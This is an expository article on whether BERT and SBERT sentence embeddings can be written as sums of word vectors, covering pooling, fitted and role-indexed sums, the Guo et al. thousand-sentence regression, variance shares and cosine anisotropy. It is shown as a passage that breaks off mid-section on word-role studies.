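# Are BERT Sentence Vectors Sums of Word Vectors? Additivity and Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings

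## How BERT turns a sentence into a vector, and what it would mean for that vector to be a sum

A sentence embedding, or sentence vector, is a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence. Search and clustering programs use these vectors to find sentences with similar meanings. Many of the encoders that produce sentence vectors are based on BERT, a neural network for language that Google researchers published in 2018.

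A sentence vector is additive if it is a sum of parts that each belong to one word and stay the same in every sentence containing that word. The vector for "The cat sat on the mat" would then equal a part for "cat" plus a part for "sat" plus a part for "mat". If the part for "cat" changes with the verb, no such sum can reproduce the vector exactly, and the remainder is an interaction between words. Whether sentence vectors are additive matters for interpreting them, and it bears on the old question in linguistics and philosophy of how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words.

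The numbers in a vector work like coordinates. Two vectors add entry by entry, so (1, 2) plus (3, 0) is (4, 2). The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Length doesn't affect the result, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1. This is why researchers use "sum" and "average" interchangeably. The average of six word vectors is their sum divided by six, so both have the same cosine with any other vector.

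### From tokens to one vector

BERT works on tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT* has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, give the example of "bookshelf", which splits into "book" and "shelf". Their test corpus of a thousand sentences includes "The cat sat on the mat.", which has seven tokens (six words and the full stop). BERT adds a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input and a separator at the end, which makes nine.

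Each token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors. The first belongs to the token itself, the second to its position in the input, and the third to its segment, because BERT can take two sentences at once and has to mark which is which. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, write this out for a two-sentence example, counting positions from zero at [CLS]. In the same notation the starting vector for "cat" is

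$$\vec{\text{cat}} + \vec{p}(2) + \vec{seg}_A$$

The position vector is necessary because this type of network has no other representation of word order.

At this stage, additivity holds by construction. The average of the nine starting vectors is an average of fixed word vectors plus a constant that is the same for every nine-token input. "The mat sat on the cat" would give the same result, since it has the same words and fills the same positions. Any departure from a sum of word vectors must therefore come from later processing.

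The token vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each vector has 768 numbers throughout the smaller version and 1,024 throughout the larger. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at each position using the vectors at all the other positions, to the left and to the right. The main training task requires this mixing. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each text at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding words.

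BERT's output vector for "cat" is contextual, meaning that it belongs to this occurrence of "cat" in this sentence. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word one static vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to a river or to finance. To measure how far contextual vectors stray from a common core, Mickus and colleagues ran a collection of books through the larger BERT and checked whether each token's vector was closer to the average for its own word or for another word. For 25.9% of tokens, another word's average was closer. Yet the averages were good word vectors. Their cosines correlated at 0.705 with human similarity ratings for 2,290 word pairs, compared with 0.669 for a word2vec model. So a word has a recognisable centre in BERT's space, but many of its occurrences lie far from it.

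Pooling turns the nine output vectors into one. The common choices are to average them, to keep only the vector at [CLS], or to take the largest value in each coordinate. Devlin and colleagues used the [CLS] vector for classification tasks after further training on each task. They noted in a footnote that without such training, the vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) supports that warning with measurements. It compared the cosines of several kinds of sentence vectors with people's similarity ratings in seven collections of sentence pairs, and reported the agreement as a rank correlation multiplied by 100. The [CLS] vector of unmodified BERT scored 29.19 on average, and the mean of BERT's output vectors scored 54.81. Averaged GloVe vectors, which are the same for a given word in every context, scored 61.32.

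Their remedy, SBERT, passes two sentences through two copies of BERT with identical weights and pools each output into a vector, by averaging unless the user chooses otherwise. It feeds the vectors $u$ and $v$, together with their entry-by-entry absolute difference $|u-v|$, to a small classifier that decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Training used about a million labelled pairs and updated BERT's own weights to reduce the classifier's errors. After this training, the base version of SBERT scored 74.89 on the similarity collections.

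SBERT was also designed for speed. Ordinary BERT compares two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes almost 50 million runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. SBERT computes one vector for each sentence, which takes about five seconds for all 10,000, and then compares the vectors by cosine similarity.

This history explains why researchers who test additivity usually work with SBERT. Guo and colleagues said they chose it in 2023 because unmodified BERT produces low-quality sentence vectors. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used an SBERT model again in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, alongside vectors from OpenAI and from the larger language model Llama. The choice is sensible, because there is little point in decomposing a vector that hardly reflects the sentence. However, the vectors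 called "BERT sentence embeddings" throughout the 2023 paper come from a network trained further to compare sentences, so a sum that holds for them need not hold for BERT as Google released it.

### Why a sum seemed likely

Before BERT, people made sentence vectors by adding up word vectors, and this worked fairly well. *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings* (2015) compared plain averaging of word vectors with more complex methods, including LSTMs, which are networks that process a sentence one word at a time and store information about earlier words. The LSTMs did best on data like their training data. Averaging did much better than they did on other kinds of text, although an LSTM was still very good at classifying sentiment.

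Wieting and Gimpel (2017) soon qualified this result in *Revisiting Recurrent Networks for Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*. They trained on whole sentence pairs instead of phrases, regularised more aggressively, and averaged the LSTM's internal states over the sentence. The LSTM then outperformed word averaging, so some of the earlier advantage of sums evidently came from how researchers had trained the competing models.

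Averaging has nonetheless come back, partly because it takes so little computation. *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a compact static encoder for Russian, explains that the whole computation consists of looking up vectors and pooling them. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) extracts one fixed vector per word from an SBERT-type encoder, refines these vectors with further training, and represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors. On some data sets this rivalled SimCSE, a basic contextual sentence encoder.

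All this is evidence that a sum of word vectors can be a useful sentence vector, but it is weaker evidence about what BERT computes. Two kinds of sentence vector can do equally well on a similarity benchmark and still differ, and an average of static vectors is the same for "The cat sat on the mat" and "The mat sat on the cat".

The other source of optimism was word2vec, a method that learns static vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) popularised its best-known example, that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to the vector for "queen". A companion paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". But the same paper acknowledged that idiomatic phrases are not compositions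 of their individual words.

The examples depend on a rule in the standard procedure. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that it forbids the three input words as answers. When he lifted the ban, the nearest word to the computed point was the starting word in 93% of cases, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would typically give "king". His baseline, which does no arithmetic and returns the nearest neighbour of the starting word, solved 70% of the singular-to-plural problems. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when the input words were allowed as answers. They also showed how much the results depend on which analogies an author reports. Guo and colleagues (2025) refer to "strong criticism" of the king-and-queen examples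 as "often cherry-picked" and unlikely to generalise.

The criticism does not reduce the effect to nothing. Averaged over all categories in one of Linzen's word2vec spaces, the arithmetic still solved 60% of the problems with the ban in place, 36 percentage points more than the nearest-neighbour baseline. More recently, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, had people rate answers to word analogies from humans and from six language models. Better-rated answers tended to lie closer to the point that the vector arithmetic predicts. And there is now a reasonable account of where the regularity comes from. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, model each word as a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assume that every attribute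 affects the word's company independently of the rest. Let $M(i,j)$ be the ratio between how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together and how often they would do so by chance. Under the assumption, $M$ is a product with one factor per attribute, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log M(i,j)=\sum_{k}\log P^{(k)}\!\left(\alpha_i^{(k)},\alpha_j^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ records whether word $i$ has attribute $k$. Word vectors built from these logarithms are a constant plus one term per attribute, so "king" and "queen" differ by exactly the same vector as "man" and "woman".

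The sum in this derivation is over the attributes of a single word, and the independence assumption is also about those attributes. A separable component for royalty in the vector for "king" therefore does not guarantee a separable component for "king" in the vector for "The king slept". Researchers extended the idea from words to sentences as a hypothesis, which has to be tested separately.

### Four different claims

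"The sentence vector is a sum of word vectors" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. We write $s$ for the sentence vector that the encoder produces.

(a) The first claim is that $s$ is the average of the contextual vectors. With $h_i$ for the output vector at position $i$,

$$s(\text{The cat sat on the mat.})=\tfrac{1}{9}\left(h_0+h_1+h_2+\dots+h_8\right)$$

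where $h_2$ is the vector at "cat" and $h_6$ the vector at "mat". For any encoder with mean pooling this is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. It has no bearing on additivity, because each $h_i$ depends on the entire sentence. Put "dog" in place of "cat" and all nine terms can change, including the one at "mat". With [CLS] pooling even this trivial sum disappears.

(b) A much bolder claim is that $s$ is a sum of standalone word vectors. Feed each word to the encoder by itself, write $e(\text{cat})$ for the vector that comes out, and add:

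$$s(\text{The cat sat on the mat.})\approx k\,\big[e(\text{the})+e(\text{cat})+e(\text{sat})+e(\text{on})+e(\text{the})+e(\text{mat})\big]$$

The factor $k$ only sets the length. The word vectors in this version can't be adjusted, so it is easy to test but can easily fail. A lone "mat" enters the network at position 1 with only the special tokens around it, whereas in the sentence it is at position 6, after a verb and a preposition. A lone "bank" must get a single vector for both of its senses. If the sum fails, the cause may be these unusual inputs rather than the idea that words make separate contributions.

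(c) The third claim drops the standalone vectors and asks only whether some set of word vectors would do, one per word. These are fitted word vectors: a regression estimates them from many sentence vectors at once. For sentences of the form "The … … on the …", with a constant $b$ for the shared frame,

$$s(\text{The cat sat on the mat.})\approx b+x(\text{cat})+x(\text{sat})+x(\text{mat})$$

*On Compositionality in Data Embedding* (2023) introduced a test of this general kind for sentence vectors. The fitted $x(\text{cat})$ is what "cat" contributes, on average, to the vectors of the sentences in the sample. It may not resemble the vector the encoder gives for "cat" alone, and a different sample could yield a different $x(\text{cat})$.

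Averaging can also produce one vector per word, without regression. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) averages each token's contextual vectors over a Wikipedia corpus to get a static vector (for "the", this means averaging 6,470,356 vectors), then averages the static vectors of the tokens in a sentence to get the sentence vector. The formula has the same form as the one above, but the static vectors were not fitted to match BERT's own sentence vectors.

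Adding word vectors in a different order doesn't change their sum, so the formula gives "The cat sat on the mat" and "The mat sat on the cat" the same vector, however the word vectors are obtained.

(d) The last claim is the role-indexed sum, which lets a word have one vector as subject and another as object:

$$s(\text{The cat sat on the mat.})\approx b+x_{\text{subj}}(\text{cat})+x_{\text{verb}}(\text{sat})+x_{\text{obj}}(\text{mat})$$

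("Mat" is strictly the object of a preposition, but Guo and colleagues count it as the object, and the simplification does no harm.) The reversed sentence now gets $x_{\text{subj}}(\text{mat})$ and $x_{\text{obj}}(\text{cat})$, so its vector can differ. What the formula still excludes is any influence of one word on another's contribution. The cat has to contribute the same vector whether it sat or slept. That yields a sharp prediction, with the same geometry as the king-and-queen example:

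$$s(\text{cat sat mat})-s(\text{dog sat mat})=s(\text{cat slept mat})-s(\text{dog slept mat})$$

Each triple here stands for a full sentence. If the two differences are unequal, the gap between them is interaction, which no choice of subject, verb and object vectors can remove.

Claim (b) implies (c), and (c) implies (d). If standalone vectors add up to the sentence vector, a regression can find fitted vectors that do too. If one fitted vector per word is enough, a role-indexed sum can use the same vector for a word in every role. The reverse implications don't hold, so we can infer little about the standalone vector for "cat" from a good fit for a role-indexed sum.

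Published results do not always distinguish these claims. In 2023, Guo and colleagues hypothesised in general terms that a sentence vector approximately equals the sum of vectors for its words. Their corpus combines ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects, all distinct, so each appears in only one role. The fitted sum and the role-indexed sum are therefore the same equation, and the data cannot be evidence for one over the other.

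Under the principle of compositionality, the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The combining operation need not be addition, so a representation can be compositional without being additive.

A sentence vector can be compositional without being a sum. If an encoder multiplied the subject's vector by the verb's, entry by entry, the parts would completely determine the result, but the subject's contribution would change with every verb. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) leaves the operation open for compounds and adjective-noun pairs. It compares six ways of combining two word vectors and finds that ridge regression, which learns from data how to weight them, accounts well for the vector of the pair. Guo and colleagues (2023), by contrast, build addition into their definition, so that a vector counts as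 compositional only if a few component vectors add up to it. The 2025 paper is more careful, acknowledging that the mapping from parts to whole could be non-linear and limiting its own tests to the linear, additive case.

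## Testing whether subject, verb and object contributions can be separated

Zhaozhen Xu, Zhijin Guo and Nello Cristianini tested the role-indexed sum directly in *On Compositionality in Data Embedding*, and Guo and colleagues described the experiment in more detail later in 2023. Because the design is so regular, most of its results reduce to a few averages, and readers can work out how much they can conclude from the published numbers.

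### The thousand sentences

The 1,000 sentences combine each of ten subjects with each of ten verbs and ten objects, following the pattern of "The cat sat on the mat." Guo and colleagues chose words that make every sentence seven tokens long, which prevents a longer subject from shifting every later word to a new position.

An SBERT model turns each sentence into 768 numbers. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $U$, with 1,000 rows and 768 columns. A second matrix, $A$, records which words each sentence contains. It has 30 columns, one per word, and the row for "The cat sat on the mat." has a 1 in the columns for "cat", "sat" and "mat" and a 0 in the other 27. The unknown is a matrix $X$ with one 768-number vector for each word, and the hypothesis is

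$$AX = U$$

The row for our example is the equation $x(\text{cat})+x(\text{sat})+x(\text{mat})=s$. It has no separate constant for the shared frame, so the word vectors have to include the frame's contribution.

Each of the 768 coordinates has 1,000 equations and only 30 unknowns, so an exact solution would be a remarkable accident. Guo and colleagues used the pseudo-inverse, a standard matrix operation that finds the $X$ with the smallest loss:

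$$L=\|AX-U\|^2$$

This is the squared error summed over all sentences and coordinates.

They also tested whether the fitted word vectors could predict the vector of a left-out sentence. For each of the 1,000 sentences, they solved the system with the other 999 and added up the sentence's three fitted word vectors. They then computed the cosine between this prediction and the real vector, and checked whether they could use it to pick out the right sentence among all 1,000.

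The shuffled baseline randomly re-paired the sentence vectors with the word labels and ran the same computations, 100 times in all. After shuffling, the labels "cat", "sat" and "mat" might be paired with the vector of a sentence that contains none of these words.

The loss was 100.14 with the correct pairing, while the lowest loss in the 100 shuffles was 335.65. The average cosine between predicted and real vectors was 0.9844, higher than in any shuffle. The prediction retrieved the right sentence 99.5% of the time, failing for about five sentences in the whole corpus, compared with 0.4% retrieved correctly in the best shuffle. Guo and colleagues concluded that a sum of subject, verb and object components effectively represents BERT sentence vectors, but added that the vectors also contain properties other than words.

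### What the least-squares fit computes

At the least-squares solution, the errors over the 100 sentences containing "cat" add up to zero, and the same holds for every other word. This condition is easy to satisfy on a complete grid, because the "cat" sentences contain each verb and each object ten times. Their average therefore differs from the corpus average only because of "cat".

Let $f(i,j,k)$ be the vector of the sentence with subject $i$, verb $j$ and object $k$, and let $m$ be the grand mean, the average of all 1,000 vectors. Let $m^S_i$, $m^V_j$ and $m^O_k$ be the averages over the 100 sentences that contain the given subject, verb or object. The fitted vector is then

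$$\hat f(i,j,k)=m+(m^S_i-m)+(m^V_j-m)+(m^O_k-m)=m^S_i+m^V_j+m^O_k-2m$$

Each of the three averages includes the grand mean, so the formula subtracts it twice. The terms in brackets are the main effects of a three-way analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing variation among several factors and their combinations.

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues prove that, for any encoder, averages of this kind give the best additive fit for a grid with any number of factors. Their experiments use CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They call the fitted vectors "ideal words" and stress that these are not the vectors the encoder gives for real words. For example, in a set of phrases about green, red and blue cars and houses, the fitted vector for "green" would include half of whatever is special about "green house".

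The difference between fitted and standalone vectors is large in CLIP. On captions that combine an adjective with an object, the fitted sums had an average squared distance of 0.23 from the true caption vectors in one data set and 0.16 in another. When Trager and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of separate captions for the adjective and the object, they got distances of 0.43 and 0.51.

The fitted word vectors are not unique. Adding any vector to all ten subject vectors and subtracting it from all ten verb vectors leaves every sentence's sum unchanged, and the same is true of verbs and objects. $A$ has 30 columns, but its rank is therefore 28, with one dimension for the grand mean and nine for each role. The data determine the difference between $x(\text{cat})$ and $x(\text{dog})$, but not $x(\text{cat})$ itself.

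Guo and colleagues write the pseudo-inverse as $(A^TA)^{-1}A^T$, but $(A^TA)^{-1}$ doesn't exist when $A$ lacks full column rank. The general pseudo-inverse still exists and gives the shortest possible solution. On the full grid, this solution gives each word its own main effect plus a third of the grand mean $m$. Two fitted word vectors can thus have a high cosine merely because both contain $m/3$. In a corpus where words change role, anyone comparing a word's subject vector with its object vector has to deal with this shared term first. Trager and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping $m$ separate and requiring the vectors within each role to sum to zero, which makes the solution unique.

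### Interaction in a grid of four sentences

A smaller grid shows what the sum leaves out. Take two subjects and two verbs, keep the object fixed, and suppose the encoder gives these invented two-number vectors:

| | sat | slept | mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | (8, 5) | (6, 1) | (7, 3) |
| **dog** | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| **mean** | (5, 4) | (5, 2) | (5, 3) |

With only two factors, the prediction is the subject mean plus the verb mean minus the grand mean. For "cat sat" this is (7, 3) + (5, 4) − (5, 3) = (7, 4), but the real vector is (8, 5). The error is (1, 1) for "cat sat" and "dog slept", and (−1, −1) for the other two sentences.

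No better choice of word vectors exists, and the reason is visible in the differences. Replacing "dog" with "cat" changes the vector by (6, 2) when the verb is "sat" and by (2, −2) when it is "slept". The gap between these two changes is the interaction contrast:

$$f(a,b)-f(a',b)-f(a,b')+f(a',b')$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the two subjects, and $b$ and $b'$ are the two verbs. In the example the contrast is (4, 4), four times the error of each fitted sentence, apart from the sign. Any single word's vector is added once and subtracted once in the contrast, so it cancels. Trager and colleagues prove more generally that a grid is additive if and only if the difference between two sentence vectors never depends on the words the sentences share.

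The four vectors have a total squared distance of 28 from the grand mean, and the squared errors add up to 8, so the sum of word effects accounts for 20/28, or 71%, of the variation. Yet the average cosine between the predicted and real vectors is 0.997. The cosine can be nearly perfect even when the words interact substantially, which is a reason to look at the share of variation explained in the real experiment before the cosine.

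### How much of the variation is additive

Each coordinate of the 1,000 vectors has 1,000 degrees of freedom. The grand mean uses one and the main effects use 27. The remaining 972 belong to interactions: 81 each for subject with verb, subject with object and verb with object, and 729 for combinations of all three. An encoder in normal use gives the same sentence the same vector every time, so this whole remainder is interaction, whereas in most applications of analysis of variance part of it would be measurement noise.

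Guo and colleagues do not report the share of variation that the main effects explain, so the estimate here is this report's own, calculated from their losses. Shuffled labels explain on average 27/999, or 2.7%, of the variation by chance. The shuffled loss of 335.65 is therefore about 97.3% of the total variation, which puts the total at about 335.65 × 999/972 = 345. If the published losses are squared, as in the formula for $L$, the real loss of 100.14 is 29% of this total, and the main effects explain about 71%.

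The published losses might instead be unsquared norms, since numerical software often returns norms that way. In that case both numbers have to be squared before the comparison, which gives a remainder of about 9%, so the sum explains about 91%. Under either reading, the estimate of the share explained is slightly low, because 335.65 is the lowest shuffled loss, not the average.

On either reading, main effects dominate in these sentences. But an interaction share of 29% would seriously qualify the claim that the vectors are sums, whereas at 9% the sum would be a good working approximation.

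### Why the cosine looks so high

Suppose every sentence vector consists of a shared part with squared length 9, identical in all sentences, and an own part with squared length 1. Let the own parts of different sentences be unrelated, so that they are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between two such vectors is

$$\frac{9+0}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.9$$

A prediction can do even better without containing any information about the words. The shared part alone has a cosine of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.949, with every vector in the set.

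Large shared parts are common in language models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average vector for each vocabulary item in GPT-2, an older text-generating model. At the last layer, the mean of these averages had a length of 379, and an item's average typically lay about 0.3 of that length away from it. The ratio of the squared lengths is about 0.09 to 1, close to that in the invented example. The paper subtracts the mean before computing cosines because of this shared offset.

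SBERT is less affected than many encoders. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the average cosine between two SBERT vectors was between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on the input, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for averaged vectors from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT without the sentence training. But the thousand test sentences are far more alike than invoices, because they share the articles, the preposition and the grammar. Any contribution from this frame also goes into the shared part.

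This crowding is usually called anisotropy, a term that covers two properties. One is an offset shared by all the vectors, which raises the average cosine of random pairs, as in the example. The other is variation concentrated in a few directions, which can occur without any offset. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) measures the second property with IsoScore, which doesn't change when all the vectors shift by the same amount. Subtracting the grand mean removes the offset but not the concentration, so a few strong directions can still determine a cosine afterwards.

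*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) explains why two vectors with a high cosine can still be less similar than average. If random pairs of words had an average cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word would mean that the occurrences were unusually different. The paper therefore subtracts this average from each score.

For a test of additivity, the shuffled predictions provide a more suitable reference point, because they contain the shared part but almost no correct information about the words. The error ratio compares how far the real and shuffled predictions fall short of a perfect cosine:

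$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{real cosine}}{1-\text{shuffled cosine}}$$

The error ratio is 0 when the sum is perfect and 1 when it does no better than shuffled labels. When the shared part is large, the ratio is close to the share of variation the sum doesn't explain.

Guo and colleagues also applied the method to MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They computed a vector for each user from the ratings alone, then averaged the vectors of users with the same gender and age, which gave 14 groups. They tried to write each group's vector as a gender part plus an age part, then repeated the test with occupation added, on 241 groups.

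| Parts in the sum | Real cosine | Shuffled cosine | Error ratio | Correct group retrieved | Same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age | 0.998 | 0.965–0.990 | 0.06–0.20 | 79% | 0–14% |
| Gender, age, occupation | 0.971 | 0.962–0.968 | 0.76–0.91 | 23% | 0–8% |

A cosine of 0.971 is a poor result here, although it is close to 1, because shuffled cosines reach 0.968. The error ratio and the retrieval rate also indicate a poor result.

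For the sentences, Guo and colleagues state only that the real cosine exceeded every shuffled one. The variation estimates allow a rough reconstruction of the rest. If the sum explains 71%, the shared part must make up about 89% of the squared length to give a cosine of 0.9844, almost exactly as in the 9-to-1 example. Shuffled predictions would then score about 0.95, and the error ratio would be about 0.28. If the sum explains 91%, the shared part is about 64%, shuffled predictions would score about 0.80, and the error ratio would be about 0.08. After subtracting the grand mean, the overall cosine between predicted and real vectors would be about 0.84 in the first case and 0.96 in the second.

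### What the controls rule out

Shuffling destroys every connection between the words and the vectors. When the real pairing does better than all 100 shuffles, we can reject the hypothesis that the vectors are unrelated to the words, but hardly anyone believed that about a working sentence encoder. Guo and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that a sum represents the vectors, even though vectors with large interactions between words could pass the same test.

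A sum can pass this test while explaining little of the variation. Shuffled labels explain about 2.7% of the variation on this grid, with little spread around that value, so a sum that explained 5% with the real labels would almost certainly beat all 100 shuffles. Both MovieLens tests reached the same significance level as the sentence test, including the one with occupation, where the loss was 17.87 against 18.90 for the best shuffle. A test on word2vec vectors for 278 words, which Guo and colleagues split into roots and suffixes, also reached that level, with a loss of 38.85 against 44.06 and a cosine of only 0.44. A sum can therefore reach the 1% significance level whether it fits the vectors well or very badly. Guo and colleagues caution, when they discuss a related test, that rejecting the null hypothesis does not conclusively affirm the alternative.

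Leaving out one sentence addresses a different concern, that the fit might be good only because it has already used the sentence it predicts. This was unlikely to be a serious problem with 28 free vectors and 1,000 sentences. In a balanced grid, the leave-one-out error of a sentence is exactly its ordinary error multiplied by 1000/972, an increase of 2.9%. The prediction test is therefore nearly the same as the original fit.

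The missing sentence is also not very new. When "The cat sat on the mat." is left out, each pair of its content words ("cat" and "sat", "cat" and "mat", "sat" and "mat") still occurs in nine other sentences. In the grid of four, by contrast, leaving out "dog slept" gives a prediction of (2, 3) + (6, 1) − (8, 5) = (0, −1), while the real vector is (4, 3). The error is the whole contrast of (4, 4), four times as large as in the ordinary fit.

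The paper reports its cosines inconsistently. Its results section gives 0.9844, but its discussion section gives 0.77 for sentences included in the fit and 0.64 for unseen sentences. Given the 2.9% figure, removing one sentence from a full grid of 1,000 could lower a cosine of 0.77 only to about 0.75. A fall to 0.64 suggests a smaller or less regular set of sentences, perhaps from an earlier version of the experiment. The 0.9844 appears with the description of this corpus and is compatible with the reported losses.

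Retrieval avoids the problem of the shared direction, because all 1,000 candidate vectors contain it, but it is still a lenient test of additivity. Suppose the sum explains 71% of the variation, divided equally between subject, verb and object, and set the average variation per sentence to 1. The average squared distance between the prediction and the right sentence is then 0.29. The closest competitors differ from the right sentence in one word. Changing the subject, for example, adds an average squared distance of 0.53 in the additive part, and the competitor's own interaction adds 0.29, for a total of about 0.82. The prediction will therefore be closest to the right sentence unless two words are very similar, even with almost a third of the variation outside the sum. The retrieval rate of 99.5% means that the interactions are almost always too small to confuse sentences, which is useful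 for search, but additivity requires them to be much smaller.

As a further control, Trager and colleagues computed additive fits for an untrained CLIP text encoder with random weights. The average squared error was 0.04 in one data set, where the average squared distance between two captions was 0.10, and 0.10 in the other, where that distance was 0.14. After training, the error was 0.23 and the distance 0.78 in the first data set, and 0.16 and 0.58 in the second. Training improved the fit relative to the distance between captions, but Trager and colleagues concluded that the vectors are already compositional at initialisation.

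Captions built from a template share most of their tokens, and changing one token changes the input to the network in the same way every time, so even a random encoder can produce a regular pattern. Their plots support this explanation. Phrases such as "a person in Rome" and "a building in Paris" formed a regular pattern even in the random encoder. With "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which share no word marking royalty or gender, the pattern appeared only after training. The thousand sentences are all built from one template, so some of their additivity may come from the way they are written. The same test on an untrained BERT is needed to find out how much.

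### Designs that would settle more

The existing data could already answer several questions. The most basic is how much variation the main effects explain, with the grand mean removed. The next is how the interactions divide among the three kinds of word pair and the combinations of all three words. For subject and verb, the pairwise part is

$$m^{SV}_{ij}-m^S_i-m^V_j+m$$

where $m^{SV}_{ij}$ is the average of the ten sentences that contain both words. If most of the interaction lay here, it would mean that subjects and verbs modify each other in a way that persists across objects. The grid also contains 20,250 separate subject–verb contrasts (45 pairs of subjects, 45 pairs of verbs and ten objects). A list of the largest would show which words fail to add up, and whether the failures make sense to a reader.

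Holding out whole word pairs would test prediction better than leaving out one sentence at a time. For example, a researcher would remove all ten sentences with "cat" and "sat", fit the word vectors on the rest, and predict the ten. This is only moderately harder for a sum, whose errors due to subject–verb interaction grow by about 23% instead of 2.9%. The test is most useful for comparing the sum with more flexible rules. A model with a separate vector for every subject–verb pair can do well when nine sentences with the pair remain, but it has no data to estimate that vector when all ten are removed. If a rule still predicts the missing pairs better than the sum does, that would be evidence that the words combine systematically in some way other than addition.

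A harsher test leaves out a whole block of sentences, for example every sentence that combines one of five subjects with one of five verbs. Each of these words remains in the training data, but only with partners from outside the block. The average error over the missing sentences is then exactly the contrast between the four parts of the subject–verb table, as in the grid of four. If the five subjects are animals and the five verbs describe bodily actions, this test would reveal any special effect of combining the two, which the leave-one-out test would largely hide.

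Scaling may also cause some of the error that remains after fitting a sum. Many encoders scale every vector to length 1, and the scaling factor depends on the whole sentence, so a vector that was an exact sum before scaling can stop being one afterward. For image vectors, *Not Only Text* found that a decomposition adapted to the geometry of the space classified combinations better than its linear counterpart. A similar comparison for sentences would help separate interactions between words from effects of scaling.

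The experiment's broadest weakness is that it uses only one sentence frame. A complete grid needs verbs that fit all ten subjects and all ten objects, which tends to exclude words that combine in unusual ways. In 2025, Guo and colleagues used more varied sentences, but they fitted vectors for concept labels, such as "location", rather than for words.

*Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) came closer to testing contrasts on varied sentences. Zhu and de Melo built analogies from sentence pairs such as "They travel to Havana" and "They travel to Cuba", and looked for the fourth sentence with the same arithmetic as in the king-and-queen example. With vectors from SBERT's base version, they found the right sentence in 51% of cases when the three given sentences were excluded as answers, and in 10% when they were not. Plain averages of GloVe vectors scored 82% and 41%.

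An average of GloVe vectors contains no interaction between words apart from the effect of sentence length, so most of its failures must come from the word vectors themselves. For example, the difference between the vectors for "Havana" and "Cuba" isn't exactly the same as the difference between those for "Amman" and "Jordan". SBERT's lower scores could come from interaction, or its word contributions could follow these relations less regularly. Making the same swap in both sentence pairs, such as replacing "dog" with "cat" in sentences with two different verbs, would distinguish between these explanations.

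## Who did what to whom: word roles and word order in the sentence vector

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A plain sum uses one vector per word, so it gives both sentences the same vector. A role-indexed sum can tell them apart because it uses a different vector for a word in each role. To find out which kind of sum an encoder needs, researchers need to test sentences in which words change roles, which the thousand sentences tested by Guo and colleagues did not include.

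If a role-indexed sum is correct, the verb and the frame cancel when we subtract one sentence vector from the other:

$$s(\text{dog bit man})-s(\text{man bit dog})=d(\text{dog})-d(\text{man}),\qquad d(w)=x_{\text{subj}}(w)-x_{\text{obj}}(w)$$

Here $d(w)$ is the difference that the role makes to the word's contribution. The two sentences get different vectors only if $d$ differs between "dog" and "man". If an encoder added a fixed "subject" vector to one noun and a fixed "object" vector to the other, $d$ would be the same for every noun, and swapping the nouns would not change the sentence vector. BERT's position vectors have this limitation at the input, where they are added to the word vectors. To represent who bit whom, the later layers have to make the effect of the role depend on the noun.

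### Which word weighs most

Studies of the relative weight of subject, verb and object have reached different answers for raw BERT and for encoders trained to compare sentences.

*Picking BERT's Brain* (Lepori and McCoy, 2020) examined the [CLS] vectors of unmodified BERT with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the distances within two sets of vectors. Lepori and McCoy sampled 200 sentences, measured how much the [CLS] vectors of every pair differed, and did the same for the static GloVe vectors of the sentences' verbs. A high correlation between the two sets of differences means that sentences with similar verbs tend to have similar [CLS] vectors. They repeated the comparison for subjects and objects, and across 100 samples.

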